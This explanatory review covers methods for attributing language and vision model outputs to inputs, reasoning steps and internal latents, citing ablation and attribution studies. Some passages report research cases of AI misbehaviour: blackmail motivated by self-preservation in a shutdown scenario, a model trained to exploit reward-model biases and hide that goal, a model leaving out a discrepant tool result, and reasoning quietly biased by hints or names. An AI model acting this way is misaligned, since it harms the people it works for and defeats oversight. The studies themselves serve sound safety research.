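Average attention may predict removal effects poorly because attention lacks the necessary information, or because averaging discards it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* tests this within single models, using a method called AT2. It gives each head h its own coefficient θ(h) and scores a source s as

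score(s) = Σ θ(h) × attention(h, s)

Here attention(h, s) is the total weight that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. Ordinary averaging is the special case where all the coefficients are equal.

AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, it removes a random half of the tokens and records the probability of the original response, repeating this 32 times. It then chooses the coefficients whose scores best correlate with the results across all the examples. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 responses with 32 subsets each. AT2 can then score a new response without ablations, in less than half the time of one forward pass.

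The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate surrogate model to every response with many ablations, by both the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. It consistently beat gradients and average attention, and it was accurate even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for sentences.

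Attention weights contain information about removal effects in the same model, although averaging the weights over all heads can hide it. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini processed a report of an American football match and generated the statement that a kicker had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended to unrelated passages, and the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

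A small invented example with two heads shows how averaging can go wrong:

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | 10 × (head 1 − head 2) | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Both heads give a weight of 0.4 to sentence C, perhaps only because it comes last. The average of the two heads ranks C first and has a correlation of −0.54 with the removal effects. Subtracting the second head's weights from the first's, which a plain average cannot do, cancels the weight on C and predicts all three effects exactly.

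This kind of subtraction seems necessary for real models. Cheng and colleagues trained a similar probe on eight models and found that negative coefficients made up 43% to 47% of the total absolute weight. The useful information was also spread across many heads, since the 10% with the largest coefficients held only 27% to 36% of the total.

AT2 learns its coefficients from ablations, and on a new text it only predicts what an ablation would do, so its success doesn't make attention an independent measure of influence. It also removes tokens by blocking attention to them, and the effects of that may be easier to predict from attention than the effects of deleting text. An analyst who depends on one particular score can check it by deleting that source and running the model once more.

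### Regions of an image

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to four models that take an image as input and write out their reasoning before answering. Its system, VSTREAM, divides the image into regions, typically 16 to 128, that roughly follow objects or blocks of text. For each reasoning step, VSTREAM predicts how much that step's log-probability would fall if the model could not attend to a given region.

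VSTREAM also uses one coefficient per head and 2,000 training examples with 32 random ablations each. Training took about four and a half hours on one GPU. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network did not make the predictions more accurate. The table shows the range of average results over the four models. Relevance propagation, the third method in it, traces the output backwards through the network:

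| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Drop after removing the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| VSTREAM | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

VSTREAM matched the slower method and was roughly a hundred times faster, so a user can see the scores while the model is still writing. Its predictions explained 65% of the variation in the actual effects. Random scores should have a linear datamodeling score near zero but reached about 0.3 here, so the figures are safer for comparing methods within this test than for comparing VSTREAM with AT2. Average attention scored only about 0.1 higher than random.

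The coefficients did not transfer perfectly between tasks. Kang and colleagues trained them separately on mathematics, science, documents, code and general images. Each set scored 0.70 to 0.74 on its own kind of task and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture solved the problem. The relationship between heads and removal effects depends partly on the task, so it is better to train the coefficients on varied examples.

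The predictions also became less accurate in chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, with the match between predicted and actual effects starting to fall about 20% of the way through. Kang and colleagues present this as an early warning of failure. But they trained VSTREAM only on examples that the models answered correctly, so the coefficients may not suit the attention patterns of failed reasoning. Either way, the scores are less reliable for users trying to find errors in the reasoning.

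Another warning sign in the scores themselves is that the predicted effects shifted from region to region more in failed reasoning than in successful reasoning. A measure of this shifting, taken 30% of the way through, distinguished failures from successes with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing.

### Better than its own training data

AT2 and VSTREAM are trained to predict the effects of removing parts of the input, so at best they could match the ablations they learn from. Cheng and colleagues trained a probe on leave-one-out scores and found that it did better than leave-one-out, but they measured success differently. Their method, Jevidence, is for what they call System One models, which are language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of answers without writing anything first.

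The training data were 44,747 questions with documents. For each part of a document, usually a sentence or a table row, Cheng and colleagues measured how much its removal lowered the probability of the model's chosen answer. The probe learned to predict these effects from the attention weights of each head. The researchers then tested it on 3,279 questions about contracts, clinical trials, financial reports and other texts in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer. The table shows how often the part with the highest score was one of those marked, in percent:

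| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 73.2 |
| ContextCite, 128 subsets | 86.4 | 79.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |
| AT2 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Attention from the last position | 15.6 | 16.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 |
| Attention from the last four positions | 76.4 | 80.9 | 12.6 | 13.5 |

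The two Jeff models are versions of the models to their right with extra training for such decisions. Choosing at random would score 9.9%. Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models, and the four exceptions were all Qwen3 models without the extra training. ContextCite did better than Jevidence on the two Qwen models in the table, but it takes far longer.

The last two rows add up the heads with equal weights and differ only in the positions the attention comes from. On the Gemma models, including three earlier positions raised the result from about 16% to about 80%. Most of Jevidence's advantage over AT2 also comes from using earlier positions. When Cheng and colleagues turned AT2 into Jevidence one change at a time, moving from the last position to the ones just before it raised the average over eight models from 63.1% to 83.5%. The other changes together added 18 points.

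A likely reason is that the model gathers the evidence at earlier positions and the last position copies the result from there. Chlenski and colleagues' low figures for average attention came from the last position alone, so attention at earlier positions might have predicted removal effects better. However, a better match with human-marked evidence doesn't prove that.

Another weakness is that Jevidence's score can depend on which positions it averages over. On questions about financial reports, with one of the Qwen models, it scored 69.3% when it averaged over the eight positions before the last and 93.5% with seven. An analyst would need to check this setting on each new kind of document.

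### Where the gain comes from

To find out how the probe could outperform its own training data, Cheng and colleagues grouped the test questions by what happened when they removed the marked evidence. In one group, removing a single marked part lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05. Jevidence outperformed leave-one-out in this group by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B.

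Jevidence was 20 to 30 points ahead on Jeff-1.1-Large, and 34 to 42 on Gemma-4-31B, in three other groups:

- The probability fell only when all the marked parts were missing, usually because they repeated each other.
- Unmarked parts of the document contained enough evidence for the same answer.
- The model did not need the document to answer.

In these groups, removing any one marked part changes little, so leave-one-out gives little basis for ranking them. Jevidence can still rank them because it learned from thousands of other questions how the heads attend to sentences that matter. If the heads attend to two duplicate sentences in that way, both get high scores, even though removing either one alone would change nothing.

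For duplicates, as in the OR case, this arguably makes Jevidence a better guide to influence as well. But finding evidence and measuring influence conflict when the model can answer without the document. A high score for the relevant sentence then identifies a source that, in Worledge and colleagues' terms, corroborates the answer but did not contribute to it. This is a success by Cheng and colleagues' standard, because their stated aim is to find relevant evidence, not what influenced the model.

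The same conflict arises when the model answers incorrectly. On Gemma-4-12B, Jevidence's top choice was marked as evidence for 89.9% of the questions the model got right and 85.1% of those it got wrong. This helps someone who wants to correct the answer. But if the model went wrong because it relied on an irrelevant sentence, a method that points to the right evidence instead would hide the cause of the error.

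Cheng and colleagues also asked models whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was correct. The proposed answer was the right figure, a wrong figure or the letter "x". Jevidence found the marked evidence about equally often in all three versions, while leave-one-out did much worse with the wrong figure and the letter, in some cases by 60% or more. Cheng and colleagues count this as a lack of robustness in leave-one-out. But a model can probably reject "x" without reading the report, and then no sentence in the report has much influence on its answer.

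## Can removal explain a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. It can run to hundreds of sentences. The model uses this text as input while it writes the rest, so an analyst can remove a step from it like a sentence from a document. The effect is harder to interpret, however, because each step shaped the ones after it. The later steps may still contain the removed step's result if the analyst keeps them, and the model may write the removed step again if it regenerates them.

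### One calculation, three interventions

Suppose a theatre has 17 rows of 24 seats, 39 seats are broken, and a user asks how many are usable. The model writes:

1. I need the total number of seats, minus the broken ones.
2. 17 × 24 = 408.
3. 39 seats are broken.
4. 408 − 39 = 369.

It then answers "369". An analyst can test step 2 by deleting it and keeping the later text as written, which is fixed-text deletion. With resampling, the analyst cuts the text just before step 2 and has the model write the rest again many times. The analyst can also block attention to step 2. The results might be as follows (the figures are invented):

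| Intervention on step 2 | Step 4 | Probability of "408" in step 4 | Probability of the answer "369" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As written | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fixed-text deletion | As written | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Attention blocking | As written | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Resampling | Written again | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Deleting step 2 while keeping the later text fixed has no effect on the answer, because step 4 repeats 408 and already contains 369. Resampling step 2 has an effect of 0.29, because the model gets the multiplication wrong in 30 of 100 runs and the error carries through. Both results are correct. Once step 4 is written, the answer no longer depends on step 2, but a different step 2 would have led to a different step 4. Deletion can also show that step 4 depends on step 2 if the analyst measures the effect on step 4 instead of the answer.

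Deletion can also show a larger effect than resampling. If the analyst deletes step 4 and demands an answer at once, the model has to subtract without writing anything down and may make a mistake. With resampling, the model would write the subtraction again, so step 4 would have almost no effect.

### Three methods on the same reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed the same chains of thought using resampling, attention patterns and attention blocking. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which gave 20 texts averaging 144 sentences.

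For resampling, they generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Many replacements repeat the original sentence in other words and so hide its effect. The researchers therefore kept only the runs in which the replacement, T, differed in meaning from the original sentence, S:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and increases as they differ more. Sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt scored higher than those containing recalled facts or calculations. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer, calculations scored highest.

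In one problem, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identified this sentence as the turning point. Demanding an immediate answer did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

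Calculations may also score low because the researchers compared meanings with a program that measures sentence similarity. The program would probably treat "17 × 24 = 418" as nearly the same as "17 × 24 = 408", so the filter could discard runs in which an arithmetic error changed the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues looked for receiver heads, which are attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. These heads mostly attended to sentences expressing plans, doubts or checks. Disabling 512 receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. The researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

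They compared the three methods by each sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the answer. Under resampling, this is how much more often a later sentence appears when the earlier one is kept. In one text, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The average rank correlations were:

| Methods compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
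|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and attention blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Attention blocking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Bogdan and colleagues call the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure different aspects of causation. The agreement is consistent, with a positive correlation in 19 of the 20 texts. But a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so none of these methods can replace another. The stronger agreement at short distances makes sense because blocking measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

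A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives, and the researchers corrected for this only minimally. They repeated the resampling and attention analyses on a second model and got similar results, but they did not repeat the blocking.

### When a removed idea comes back

A model can also drop an idea at one point and return to it ten sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly and counts the rounds needed before the idea stops returning, which it calls the idea's resilience. It then recalculates the idea's importance using only runs where it never reappears. This removes one source of error but may add another, because these runs may differ from the rest in other ways.

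They also tested whether researchers can study a model's reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behavior. The pattern was less clear in mathematics, where the model ignored 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of its own. An artificial edit may therefore have a weak effect only because the model didn't incorporate it into its reasoning.

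### How many steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticize the Kullback–Leibler score because it doesn't show whether a step made the final answer more or less likely, and because it can rise when probability merely moves between irrelevant answers. They use a signed difference that reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

advantage = P(final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

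Step 2 of the theatre calculation has an advantage of 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. For a stronger model that always multiplies correctly, the advantage would be zero, even though the solution needs that step. Du and colleagues accept this because the step doesn't make the answer any more predictable.

Researchers sampled 50 continuations at each step of solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They counted a step as consequential if it probably changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps met this threshold. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, nothing changed. The second time, it found a wrong sign, which raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

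Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found a larger share of important steps using fixed-text deletion. They first cut each solution at the point where the model could already give the right answer, then deleted as many of the remaining steps as they could while preserving that answer. Across five models and two sets of problems, they had to keep 18% to 31% of the steps. The two studies used different models and problems, but they also defined importance differently. For example, a routine multiplication can be impossible to delete and still have no advantage, because the model was always going to write it.

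Reading the text is a poor way to find the important steps under either definition. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified steps as removable or not with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Probes on the activations of the model that wrote the text reached about 80%. Du and colleagues trained models to spot consequential steps, and these models did fairly well on wrong solutions but poorly on correct ones.

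Much of a solution may also come after the model has settled on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the text after every sentence and demanded an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, after 13% to 23% of the text for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard competition problems:

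| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers before the jump | Answer unchanged, numbers after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little to no influence, but their comparison is uneven. When they altered the later numbers, the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the jump. Altering half the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the model does use that text.

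The sentence at the jump may not be necessary either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that text cut off just before such a jump can still contain enough for the model to work out the same answer.

### Scoring every step against every later step

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, which applies fixed-text deletion to every part of the prompt and the reasoning. It measures how each deletion changes the average log-probability per token of every later step, then fits a separate linear model, like ContextCite's, for each of those steps. One run with a part missing gives its effect on all the later steps, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. In the theatre example, AttriCoT would show that step 4 depends on step 2, although the answer no longer does.

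Wei and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation and intervenes on attention. It runs the model once, then sets the attention weights on a part to zero in a single layer and rescales the others, as in the one-head example. It then passes the result through a short network that skips any layers in between and produces new probabilities.

This calculation leaves out what Wei and colleagues call second-order effects. Deleting step 2 would also change the vectors at the positions of steps 3 and 4, because the model computed them from text that included step 2. The calculation keeps the old vectors, so information from step 2 can still reach the answer through them.

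To test the methods, Wei and colleagues calculated the top-k drop for later steps, with k rising to 20% of the preceding parts. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for school mathematics problems, where higher is better. DS marks models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and each row after the first gives the best version of that method for each model:

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
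|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors, sentence masking | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model to rank the parts | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention intervention | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The attention intervention scored only about a third to a half as high as AttriCoT, and Wei and colleagues didn't test it on their other four datasets. This is evidence against using a single layer as a shortcut, but it doesn't count against blocking attention throughout the network.

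AttriCoT's lead of 3% to 19% over Thought Anchors is less informative, because the test deletes text and measures log-probability just as AttriCoT does. The two methods were nearly equal on a set of logic puzzles. The comparison also left out Bogdan and colleagues' resampling scores, which measure how the reasoning might have gone differently.

### Does the text give the model's real reasons?

Wei and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithful" to mean either that the reasoning accurately represents the model's hidden computation or that its steps contribute to the answer. Removal tests only whether the steps contribute.

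Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They resampled four models' reasoning from cases that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect on the decision and were easy to eliminate, while sentences that made plans mattered more. This suggests that writing down the motive did not drive the blackmail. The motive could still have been present, because the prompt could have produced it without the model stating it. The researchers do not consider the result definitive.

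Conversely, written reasoning can influence a model's answer without mentioning what led the model to write that reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved increasingly long portions of each into a prompt without the hint. The more text they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning; for example, models given the hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

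Du and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in a similar test on moral judgements. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. However, they left the hint in the prompt while resampling, so it could still lead the model to the same answer regardless of the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, which showed how much of its influence passed through the written reasoning. Du and colleagues' threshold would also miss an influence made up of small effects from many sentences.

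The same problem arises when models screen job applicants. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning. Yet in a regression, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and white men. The sentences were about ordinary matters such as seniority and skills, so someone who read the model's reasoning about only one candidate would see no sign that the name had mattered.

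## What does each method show that the others miss?

Comparing a model's outputs on résumés that differ only in the name can reveal a bias. Some facts about a model do not show up when the input changes, and finding them requires evidence from inside the network. A few facts are easy to miss with either kind of method.

### The step between Dallas and Austin

The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Deleting "Dallas" would almost certainly change the answer, and replacing it with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento". Neither result shows whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. An attention map could show that some heads read from the position of "Dallas", but that would not distinguish between these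 explanations either.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the middle step with an attribution graph, which maps how latents influence each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a few active latents to predict what the feedforward blocks will output. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.
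2. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the feedforward blocks, and add error nodes, which make up the difference between its output and theirs.
3. Keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The input to each latent is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error nodes.
4. Calculate each contribution as the activation of the earlier latent multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later one.
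5. Discard the parts with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the latents and other nodes, while the graph explains only 20% less of the behavior.

In the graph for this prompt, latents for "Dallas" activated latents for "Texas". The "Texas" latents and latents for "capital" together made "Austin" more likely. Because the graph describes the transcoder version of the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but barely affected those that promote names of capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas".

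This is strong evidence for a Texas step, and no edit to the text could have provided it. But the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations are partly right.

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. One reason for the failures is that the graphs take attention weights as given. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that position. It probably did so because the earlier "Sally" also follows "Aunt".

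Removal would probably do better here, because deleting the first "Aunt" should make "Sally" less likely. That word influences the answer through attention weights, which the graph holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention weights through interactions between latents.

Graphs can also mispredict the effect of an ablation, because they are built on the assumption that the same latents stay active afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested this assumption on autoencoders that keep the k highest-scoring latents and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an ablation changes the last two scores to 2.9 and 3.0, the second latent drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 3.0.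 The standard graph would predict only that the second falls by 0.1.

In five pairs of autoencoders trained on small models, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair, repeating the selection with the predicted scores cut the median error in the predicted latent values from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But on a grammar task, these more accurate values were worse at predicting how the model's output would change. A standard graph can therefore show the wrong latents responding to an ablation and still predict the change in output better. The selection may change more or less often in Anthropic's transcoders, which use a threshold for each latent instead of selecting a fixed number.

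### Evidence that is not in the input

Removal cannot measure how a missing piece of information affects the output. Suppose the passage about the Harrow bridge ends with the flood in 1951, and a user asks whether traffic could cross in 1955. The model may answer "no" partly because no sentence reports a reopening, but the analyst cannot delete a sentence that isn't there. Leave-one-out would probably attribute nearly all of the answer to the flood sentence.

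Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this problem inside image classifiers. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. In the bridge case, such a neuron might compute

activation = max(0, flood − reopening)

where each term is 1 if the passage mentions the event and 0 if it does not. With only the flood mentioned, the activation is 1. Deleting the flood lowers it to 0, and so does adding a reopening, but an analyst who only deletes text would never discover the second effect.

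Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. Green pixels suppressed the output for "no green pixel", while red and blue pixels raised it. A standard gradient method, applied to an image without green, highlighted the red and blue pixels, even though both classes contain them. To fix this, the researchers also score the same output on images from other classes. On an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a negative score for "no green pixel", which shows that it suppresses that output.

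To see whether larger networks also encode absences, they took the 100 photographs that activated each neuron or channel most and pasted a small patch into a corner. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image. The table shows the average activation in three networks:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch from images that activate the neuron most | Patch from images that activate the neuron least |
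|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches had little effect on the first two networks, so the unnatural look of the edited photographs explains only a small part of the drop in the last column. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, they caused 0.04 of the 0.10 drop, so the evidence for that network is weaker. In ResNet-50, channels that respond to one dog breed often encoded the absence of features of similar breeds.

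Encoded absences can also leave a bias in place after researchers try to remove it. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, came with a colorful patch. The usual correction discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The researchers added a second correction, which discourages it from using a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Accuracy on new photographs, in percent, was:

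| Correction | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Presence only | 66 | 88 | 17 |
| Presence and absence | 74 | 88 | 43 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that the combined correction removed the bias, because average accuracy without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased photographs. This conclusion seems too strong, since adding a patch still cut accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%.

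Attribution graphs can also miss the effect of an absence, because they show only active latents by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which are active unless latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about a familiar person, an analyst has to ask why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". With either input removal or attribution graphs, finding the effect of an absence requires a second input, and the analyst has to guess what to put in it.

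### Where a latent is active and what drives it

Researchers often name a latent after the part of an image or text where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that such names can mislead. In one photograph, a latent they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but a pile of spilled pills elsewhere drove its activity. The latent became active only when the photograph contained both spilled pills and a frowning face. Attention had carried the information to the floor patch's position, much as an early head might copy information about a flood to the position of "closed".

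They found the pills by applying an input-scoring method to the latent's activation instead of the network's output. In terms of removal, the score of patch p for latent k is

effect(p, k) = activation of k on the full image − activation of k without p

Explaining an internal value by the inputs that produce it combines the contribution view with activation analysis. Han and colleagues mainly used relevance propagation, which estimates each input's effect without removing anything. To check the estimates, they started with a blank image and added patches back in order of their scores. The latent's activation recovered much faster than when they added the patches where the latent was most active.

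Among the first 100 latents at each layer, mismatches between location and cause were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. These cases were judged by eye, so the exact share is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because information can mix between positions more times before it reaches later layers.

Attribution to an activation covers only the path from the input to the latent. The pills drive the "Despair" latent, but the latent may have no effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues tested both the link from input to latent and the link from latent to output in a language model. The model had been trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which are programs that score responses during training, and to keep this goal secret. A latent for these biases was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. When the researchers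 removed the dialogue format but kept the words, the latent was active on only one.

The first experiment removed part of the input and measured a latent's activation, which showed that the dialogue format activated the latent. The second experiment changed activations and measured the effect on the output. One of the model's biases was a preference for ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing this latent and several related ones lowered the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

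### How much a unit contributes

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, combine the two halves into one number for each hidden unit. As in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution scores for latents, the simplest version multiplies activity by a gradient:

contribution = activation × gradient of the output with respect to the activation

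Three invented units show the difference:

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Unit A is the most active but contributes nothing, and B works against the output. Only C, the least active, supports it.

CODEC usually averages gradients over several steps because a single gradient is noisy. Its developers used it to calculate how much each channel in ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top answer for each of 50,000 photographs. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. In early layers, a channel that strongly supported the answer in some parts of a photograph usually opposed it strongly in others. This relationship weakened in later layers. Activations could not have revealed it because they are never negative in this network.

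CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. These groups matched image classes more closely than groups based on activations did, especially in the middle layers. Disabling 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two groups that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on others largely unchanged. Across the 1,000 classes, researchers needed to disable fewer channels to get this effect when they chose them by contribution instead of activation.

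A contribution is a gradient estimate and can fail in the same ways as other gradient estimates, although Melander and colleagues call it a direct causal measure. Disabling the channels gives better causal evidence. The groups also include only positive contributions, so they leave out the opposing effects that CODEC found. On a vision transformer, the method again did better than activations, but disabling channels was less effective overall than in ResNet-50.

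### Information the answer doesn't disclose

In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and told it to use a tool that runs code. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this case with a method that turns activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 before it used the tool and later relied on that result.

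An attribution graph supported this account. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while Claude read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. Deleting the tool's output would probably have left the answer at 491, suggesting that Claude had not relied on it. But this wouldn't have shown that Claude already had an answer before the tool ran. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that Claude registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

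Agreement with the graph matters because the descriptions often include invented details. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several positions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions suggested Claude recognized it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model believed.

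In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, so they knew what each model was hiding. When the word was "smile", a matching latent was strongly active at several points in the response, although the word never appeared. Deleting parts of the prompt could not have identified the word, because the model had learned it in training.

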